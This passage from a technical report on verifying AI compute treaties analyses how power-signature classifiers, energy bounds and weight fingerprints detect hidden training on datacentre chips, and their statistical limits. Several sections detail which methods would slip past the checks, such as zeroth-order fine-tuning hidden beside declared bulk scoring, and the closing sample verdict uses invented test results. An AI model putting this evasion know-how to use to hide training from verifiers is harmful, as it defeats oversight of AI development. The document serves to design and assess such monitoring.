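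Whether the check flags a zeroth-order run would probably depend on what the operator had declared. A run that computes losses on existing text does much the same work as prefill. If the operator had declared only decode and idling, the check should flag the run for the same reason it flagged all of Kimpson's undeclared prefill. If the operator had declared bulk scoring of similar texts with the same model, the run would differ only in its perturbations and weight updates, which Li and Ding's software makes very brief. Evolution strategies that score generated answers would be closer to declared decode, apart from the weight changes between rounds.

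The features may also be a problem. Kimpson adapted them from Gargiulo and Kulp, who had chosen them to separate backpropagation from inference. The forest was fitted without examples of training, but the choice of features still depended on it. A forward-only method might leave a trace that those 25 features don't capture. An evaluator could test a second set of features, chosen without reference to any kind of training, and see whether the results change.

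The datacentre detector that Kimpson and colleagues built takes its threshold from declared inference, but it still depends on recognising training. Its score is based only on a training-like cycle in the power draw, so work without one would score low even if it looked nothing like the declared inference.

Watching for longer may not help with the hard case either. Suppose a zeroth-order run made the check flag 10% of windows instead of the usual 5%. That would be 1,728 flags a day instead of 864, a difference that chance alone could hardly produce. But the flag rate on Kimpson's idle recordings was 0.1% on one day and 9% on another, with no change in workload. A verifier could rely on a small excess only after learning how much the rate varies when the workload stays the same.

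An evaluator could settle much of this with a small experiment, since Kimpson has published the recordings and the code. The evaluator would fit the check to declared work, run a zeroth-order method on the same chip, and run the test with and without the matching inference in the declaration. The results should include how far the scores lie from the threshold as well as how many exceed it, because a run that scores just above the threshold could fall below it once more work is declared.

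### What it costs on the permitted side

The verifier needs examples of every type of workload except training. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors would need code access again each time the operator introduced a type of workload with a new signature. They expect the variation within each type to be manageable, but leave open how finely to divide the types. For example, they do not know whether the same model would have a similar signature on 128 chips and on 16.

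Kimpson's results are partly encouraging. One forest could accept decode, prefill and idling together, flagging only 1 of 170 prefill windows once prefill was included in the fit. Decode also stayed recognisable over five days, with only five of 850 windows flagged, each the first of a run. But those recordings came from several sessions. When Kimpson fitted a simpler check to about four minutes of a single run, it flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. A verifier would therefore need to record each workload on several days, and presumably again after a change of model, chip or serving software.

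Adding recordings also makes the check more permissive, because each new workload widens the range of signals that count as normal. With one small model, the score ranges for declared and undeclared work nearly overlapped. Kimpson did not test how quickly the normal range grows. Requiring the operator to state which declared workload is running at each time, and comparing the chip only with that workload, would help. Signals resembling prefill would then count as abnormal on a chip declared idle. A verifier who can re-run the declared work can also limit how much hidden computation fits beside it.

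This still seems a good trade-off for most unfamiliar algorithms. A classifier may miss a new kind of training without anyone noticing, whereas a new kind of inference triggers an alarm that someone can investigate when a signature check is used. The advantage shrinks as the declaration expands to include bulk scoring and other batch work, which some operators have ordinary reasons to run and which zeroth-order training most resembles.

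## What can be certified about unseen training methods

Conformal calibration limits a signature check's false alarms, but an evaluator would also like a guarantee that the check will detect training methods nobody has recorded. The broadest such guarantee is impossible. Some narrower guarantees are possible because they cover fewer workloads, and others because they concern how much a chip computed rather than which algorithm it ran.

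### The three parts of a certificate

A certificate is a claim that, under stated assumptions, detection stays above a stated level for every workload in a stated class. It also gives the highest false-alarm rate on permitted work. One assumption might be that nobody has tampered with the current probe.

Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% accuracy on models left out of the fit was measured on 17 models. But a certificate would cover every model of a certain kind, including models that don't exist yet, so it needs an argument that connects the recorded workloads to the unrecorded ones.

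The claim that a detector "will catch any training method" covers every method and makes no assumptions. It also omits error rates, and it would be false whatever useful error rates were added.

### A limit that applies to every detector

Suppose a sensor labels the power draw in each time window as low, medium or high, and permitted work and hidden training produce these labels at slightly different rates.

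| Signal | Permitted work | Hidden training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low power | 50% | 48% | −2 points |
| Medium power | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High power | 20% | 22% | +2 points |

The total variation distance between the two kinds of work is the sum of the positive differences, which is 0.02 here. It is 0 when both produce each signal at the same rate and 1 when they have no signals in common.

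This distance limits every detector. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that permitted work produces signal *x* and *q*(*x*) for the probability that hidden training does. A detector amounts to a list *A* of signals that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the sum of *p*(*x*) over the list, and its detection rate is the sum of *q*(*x*) over the same list. The difference between the two rates is therefore the sum of *q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) over the list. Any signal that permitted work produces more often makes this sum smaller, so the best list contains only the signals that hidden training produces more often. The sum over that list is the total variation distance:

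detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ over *A* of [*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)] ≤ total variation distance

If the distance is 0.02 and the verifier tolerates 1% false alarms, no detector can catch more than 3% of the hidden training windows. This limit also applies to a detector that makes some decisions at random, because it is an average over several lists.

A detector often cannot catch even 3% of training. In the table, high power is the only signal that training produces more often than permitted work does, and it also makes up 20% of permitted work. To keep false alarms at 1%, a detector could flag one high-power window in 20, which would catch 1.1% of training. It could catch 3% only if training's extra two percentage points were in signals that permitted work almost never produces.

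A better learning algorithm cannot raise the limit. Features computed from a recording contain no more information than the recording, so the distance between two sets of features is at most the distance between the recordings. A better sensor, or a second one, can increase the distance between the recordings.

The unrestricted claim, which covers every unseen training method, fails because some training is at zero distance from permitted work. If training is defined by its effect, scoring many candidate models and keeping the best counts as training. A chip that scores finished candidates does exactly what it would do in a permitted benchmark, so a detector that watches only that chip catches this training no more often than it flags the benchmark.

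Experiments can show that the distance between two workloads is large, but rarely that it is small. Kimpson's signature check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows from each kind of disguised training and 0.6% of those from declared decode. If those rates are accurate, the distance between declared decode and each kind of disguised training was at least 0.993. A low detection rate on zeroth-order runs would not prove that they are undetectable, since a better detector might succeed.

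### What a longer recording adds

A verifier who watches for hours can combine many weak signals. For *n* independent windows, the distance between whole recordings is at most *n* times the distance for one window. If the distance for one window is 0.02, the distance for ten windows is at most 0.2.

A detector at the 3% limit would flag 1% of permitted windows and 3% of training windows. Over 1,000 independent five-second windows, or about 83 minutes, permitted work would produce about 10 flags and training about 30. A verifier who raised the alarm at 20 flags would catch about 98% of training runs and wrongly accuse fewer than 0.5% of permitted ones. Telling training from permitted work by counting the high-power windows in the table takes longer. A thousand windows would include about 200 high-power ones if the work were permitted and 220 if it were training. Each count has a standard deviation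 of about 13, so the two would often overlap. Both error rates fall below 1% only after about 10,000 windows, or 14 hours.

All this assumes that the verifier knows the rate at which permitted work is flagged and that this rate stays constant, but it changed on Kimpson's idle recordings. If the verifier knows only that permitted work gets between 1% and 3% of its windows flagged, a training run with 3% flagged is consistent with permitted work, however long the verifier watches. The windows are also not independent. A warm afternoon can affect hundreds of them in the same way, so 1,000 windows may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

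If hidden training fills only a share *ε* of the windows, the distance per window shrinks in proportion. With the 1% and 3% rates, and a permitted rate that the verifier knows exactly, the extra flags reach four standard deviations when *ε* is about 20/√*n*, where *n* is the number of windows. That is 20% of 10,000 windows, or 2,000 windows of training. Over a million windows, or 58 days, it is 2%, or 20,000 windows, so the hidden training that can go undetected grows only about tenfold when the verifier watches for a hundred times as long.

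### When a detector can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

So far we have assumed that the verifier knows how often each kind of work produces each signal. In practice, a verifier has recordings of permitted work but none of a method that nobody has invented yet. A signature check is therefore a form of out-of-distribution detection, which uses examples from a familiar source to decide whether a new input came from somewhere else.

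In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) work out when it is possible to learn to detect unfamiliar data. They call a problem learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector. The same number of examples must suffice for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

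They proved that the problem is not learnable if the sources can be anything, unless all the available detectors give the same answers. The algorithm has no information about what share of new inputs will be unfamiliar, so its detector must do well for every possible share. When nothing is unfamiliar, accepting everything makes no errors, and when nearly everything is unfamiliar, flagging everything makes almost none. To match both, a single detector would have to make almost no errors on either kind of input, which is impossible when their signals overlap. With a distance of 0.02 and equal shares of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, even the best detector errs (1 − 0.02)/2 = 49% of the time.

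Removing the overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues considered sets of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns of answers a set can produce. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary supervised learning, where the algorithm gets examples of both classes, but normally not in out-of-distribution detection, even when the two sources never produce the same signal. They concluded that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work universally.

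Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether these results were too pessimistic. They distinguished uniform from non-uniform learning. In uniform learning, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough to reach the target accuracy for every source. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm still reaches that accuracy eventually, but the number of examples it needs depends on the source and may have no upper limit across sources.

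Even non-uniform learning fails if the only assumption is that the sources don't overlap. Suppose, for example, that each detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. Any finite set of permitted numbers leaves infinitely many candidates for the forbidden one. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that if a share *α* of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below *α*(1 − *α*) for all non-overlapping sources. With 1% unfamiliar inputs, that limit is 0.99%, compared with an error of 1% for a detector that accepts everything.

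Stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees. Suppose every prohibited signal lies more than some known distance *τ* from every permitted signal. The verifier can draw a ball of radius *τ* around each recorded window of permitted work, accept whatever falls inside a ball and flag the rest. This detector never accepts prohibited work, and its false alarms decline as recordings accumulate. The table lists Garov and Chaudhuri's main results and how well each assumption fits a monitored chip.

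| Assumption about the signals | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning | Does it hold for a monitored chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited signals never overlap | No | No | Probably not strictly, because sensor noise can blur them together |
| A known gap separates them | Yes | Yes, if permitted signals stay within a known range | Nobody has measured a gap for any forward-only method |
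| No overlap, and one of the two sources spreads its signals smoothly | Yes | Yes, if permitted signals stay within a known range | Noise may supply the smoothness, but it also causes overlap |
| No overlap, and permitted signals form a region without dents or holes | Not with two or more features | No | Doubtful, since idling, prefill and decode probably form separate clusters |
| The same, with permitted signals spread out over the region | Yes | No | Doubtful for the same reason |

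The known range is the easiest condition to accept, because a chip's power has a maximum. The gap is the most useful condition but the hardest to justify, because it must hold for every prohibited method, including those not yet invented. Assuming a gap means assuming most of what the certificate was supposed to prove.

Even with a gap, the number of recordings needed may be impractical. Kimpson's check uses 25 features, and dividing the range of each into ten steps gives 10²⁵ cells, far more than anyone could record. Real windows occupy only a small part of that space, but nobody has measured how small.

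Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be learned when the number of possible signals is finite. Kimpson's recordings technically meet this condition. The probe takes about a million 16-bit readings in each five-second window, so there are about 2^(16 million) possible windows. The theorem doesn't help here, because the set of detectors would have to include nearly every possible rule for sorting those windows, and learning the right one could take an astronomical number of recordings.

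A closed list of declared work allows a condition that is closer to useful. Fang and colleagues showed that, with finitely many permitted sources, detection is learnable exactly when, for each permitted source, a single detector is nearly the best on that source and on all the unfamiliar sources. The operator's declaration can fix the permitted sources, but the unfamiliar ones still depend on which training methods the certificate covers. The condition fails if one of those methods produces the same signals as declared work.

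Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data have convenient properties. That is plausible for workload detectors too, given how well they do on familiar kinds of training. But an operator chooses the training method, and could choose one that produces data without those properties.

### Why a test cannot be sensitive in every direction

Even a verifier who knew exactly how permitted work behaves could not build a test that is good at detecting every departure from it. In 2000 the statistician Arnold Janssen proved that any test of whether data fit a known distribution has appreciable power only against departures in a limited number of directions. It flags departures in other directions hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

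A simplified case shows why. Suppose permitted work produces 100 kinds of window, all equally often, and the verifier accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. The test can then flag five of the 100 kinds. Suppose a new training method always produces the same one of these kinds, but nobody can predict which. The test always catches the method if that kind is one of the five and never catches it otherwise. Averaged over all 100 possibilities, the detection rate is 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, and flagging a different five kinds doesn't change the average.

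The average over all directions is too pessimistic, because computation doesn't depart from permitted work in every mathematically possible way. A verifier can do better only by knowing which directions to check. The features in Kimpson's check reflect a guess about these directions, which worked well on disguised backpropagation. For new algorithms, a better guide might be what a chip must physically do to run large matrix multiplications and write new weights. Someone has to argue for the chosen directions, and the certificate has to state that argument as an assumption.

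### Certificates with a smaller class

One well-studied certificate covers every input within a small distance of a recorded one. The simplest version requires a limit on how fast the detector's score can change. If a window scores 0.2 above the threshold and the score can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, the detector will flag every window less than two units away.

The random forests in the classifier studies don't have gradual scores, since a tiny change in one feature can send a window down a different branch of a tree. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee that works for any classifier. The verifier adds random noise to a window many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the majority answer. If a share *p* of the copies is flagged, the majority cannot change for any window within a radius of

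*σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it. With *σ* = 1 and 90% of the copies flagged, the radius is 1.28 units.

This guarantee would help against small changes to a known workload, such as slightly different timing. It covers a new learning algorithm only if the algorithm's windows happen to lie close to recorded training, and nothing in the proof makes that likely. A larger radius would eventually include permitted workloads, and the radius can hardly grow on a feature such as arithmetic density, where prefill can look just like training.

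Bounds on the chance of missing the next family of training methods cover methods that haven't been recorded. For example, if a classifier detects all 20 families it is tested on, the limit on that chance is 14%. But these bounds don't give a detection rate for any particular method, and they don't hold when an operator deliberately chooses the method.

### Bounding how much a chip computed

A verifier can bound the amount of hidden computation without knowing which algorithm ran. Kimpson and colleagues derived such a bound from power draw, and their argument applies to any learning method because every operation uses energy. Their worst-case figure for an A100 is 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity, assuming the verifier can read the power draw and confirm the number format of the declared work.

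Energy and time each limit the hidden work. Declared operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, depending mostly on the data. A verifier who doesn't know the true cost has to allow for the highest, and the difference could pay for hidden operations, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules. The chip's overhead was also uncertain by about 41 watts, enough for another 0.26 of capacity. If declared work takes up a share *h* of capacity, the energy limit on hidden work is

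*h* × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The fastest number format on an A100 runs at twice the rate of the declared one, so the time limit is 2(1 − *h*). This limit falls as *h* rises, while the energy limit rises because a busier chip leaves more uncertainty about energy. The two limits meet at 1.16 when the declared work uses 42% of capacity.

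Re-running the declared work tightens the energy limit. The verifier runs the same computation on trusted hardware and measures the energy it uses, which replaces the range from 1.10 to 2.19 with a small allowance for differences between the two machines. Kimpson and colleagues assumed an allowance of 0.05 picojoules, which lowers the bound to 0.34. Measurements on three more A100s agreed within 2–3%, which supports the assumption for chips of the same model. For hardware from another maker, they considered an allowance of 0.2, which raises the bound to about 0.54.

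Re-running helps only if the verifier also observes the chip's clock speed, because energy per operation depends on voltage, which changes with the clock. Otherwise, the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues considered reports from the chip, clocks locked by the facility, and an antenna near the rack, and concluded that nobody can deploy any of these yet. An evaluator today could therefore justify a figure near 1.16 but not 0.34.

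The lowest figure, 0.059, depends on assumptions about the hidden work. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that each hidden operation uses at least 2.53 picojoules, the lower of two measurements on blocks of a real Transformer. That assumption may fail for unseen training methods, because a new algorithm might use operations that need less energy. Kimpson and colleagues describe the figure as a case study, not a general limit on useful computation.

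These bounds can support a rule about large training runs. At full speed in the declared format, 10,000 A100s would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the verifier measured every chip separately, a bound of 1.16 would let the site hide up to 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A bound of 0.34 would let it hide up to 8 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, so the verifier could certify that the site had not hidden a run above the threshold, whatever algorithm it used. Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out a bound for a whole facility, where many chips share power and cooling. They also read power from the chip's own counter, because they were calibrating the method.

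Fine-tuning uses too little computation for this approach to rule it out. The Adam runs by Yang and colleagues each took the equivalent of 15,360 forward passes on an 8-billion-parameter model. If the texts average 200 tokens, that is about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. A bound of 0.059 allows about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations per A100 per day, enough for about 30 such runs. Their zeroth-order runs used about 42 times as much computation, so hiding one on a single A100 would take a little over a day.

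### Checks that do not need to recognise an algorithm

Other checks test whether the declared work accounts for everything a chip did. Baker and colleagues base their proposal on such checks. The verifier confirms that declared models and outputs came from the declared weights, data and code, and separately that the declared clusters had no large undeclared uses. An unknown learning algorithm would make one of these claims false even if no one could identify it as training. The table applies their six verification layers to this case.

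| Layer | What could reveal an unseen method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Records of what the chip ran | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers the verifier may not trust |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that the declared work doesn't explain | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors and re-running | Declared work that doesn't reproduce, or computation that doesn't add up | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
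| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people who worked on the run | Depends on how many people took part and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Intercepted plans, or informants | Hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues designed the layers for thousands of chips running for months, and they expect sensors and staff reports to be unreliable for much smaller jobs. Network taps and chip security features might still work for smaller jobs, but a tap would record no unexplained traffic from a zeroth-order run on a single GPU. Staff reports may also be weaker for a private algorithm that only a few people know, though a large run would need many people to operate it.

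Baker and colleagues think that states could probably circumvent the technical layers on and around the chip until research makes substantial progress, but that programmes that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation.

A counter inside the chip would also work for any algorithm. Ansari reviews designs that would count a chip's operations and stop it at a licensed limit. One design spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but engineers built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

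Ansari also argues that treaty equipment should reveal tampering but need not prevent it completely, as with nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras. This makes the assumption behind a certificate more realistic, because the evaluator only has to assume that nobody can alter the meter without leaving signs that an inspector would find.

### Whether learning must leave a trace

A critic might object that learning physically changes a system, so it must leave a trace that a sufficiently good sensor should detect.

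Updating a model's weights must leave a physical trace, but the trace may be far too small to matter. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Rewriting an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter would then take at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, which a chip drawing 700 watts uses in less than a trillionth of a second. Real memory uses far more energy, so the actual trace of an update is much larger. But its size depends on the software, as Li and Ding's system showed, and no physical law keeps it above what a current probe can detect. A classifier must also distinguish the trace from those of permitted work, which writes to memory all the time.

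As the objection suggests, a verifier would do better to check the stored parameters directly, because learning that changes a model changes them. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the fingerprint. If the verifier fingerprints the declared weights before and after a period of service, a mismatch shows that they changed, whether through backpropagation, evolution strategies or an unknown method.

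This gives a certificate that covers unseen algorithms. It applies to every method that leaves the declared weights different at the end of the period, and detects them practically 100% of the time. The main assumption is that the verifier can read the chip's true memory contents, which is the hard part of Shavit's snapshot proposal. The certificate does not cover an adapter stored beside the weights or a second copy of the model held elsewhere. Monfared and colleagues' memory probe could limit the space for a second copy, but a small adapter would probably still fit.

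### A model verdict

An evaluator can combine these partial guarantees if the verdict lists measurements, bounds and assumptions separately. Kimpson's paper is a useful example because it reports false alarms by workload, tests how the check fails and states that no operator adapted to the detector.

Imagine a site with 2,000 A100s that serves two declared language models and scores texts in bulk. An evaluator has tested a signature check there. All the test results below are invented, while the power bound uses the published figure of 1.16. The verdict might read:

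> The evaluator froze the check on 1 June, then recorded 400 hours of declared work on 12 chips over 20 days. The check flagged 0.5% of decode windows, 0.8% of prefill windows and 3% of bulk-scoring windows, and it caught all 60 runs of ordinary fine-tuning. The evaluator also tested five families of training that the developers had not recorded. The check caught at least 95% of the runs using evolution strategies, Forward-Forward, direct feedback alignment and local learning, but 20% of two-sided zeroth-order runs. It caught 96% of those after the evaluator removed bulk scoring from the declaration and refitted the check. Power readings limit hidden computation of any kind to 1.16 times each chip's declared capacity. Over 30 days, that is at most 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations for the whole site, less than a fifth of the 10²⁵ threshold. This bound assumes that nobody altered the meters, that the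 declared work ran in its declared number format, and that these chips use energy like the A100s in the published measurements. Fingerprints show that the declared weights were the same at the start and end of the period, assuming the evaluator read the true contents of memory. The detection rates apply to operators who did not design their training around this check, and the evaluator must repeat the tests if the operator changes the models, the serving software or the chips. The evaluator does not claim that the check recognises training, or that it would catch a sixth family. Since it missed one family out of five, it could miss as many as 66% of all families. Zeroth-order fine-tuning beside declared bulk scoring would probably go unnoticed, and the power bound is too loose to rule out fine-tuning on any chip.
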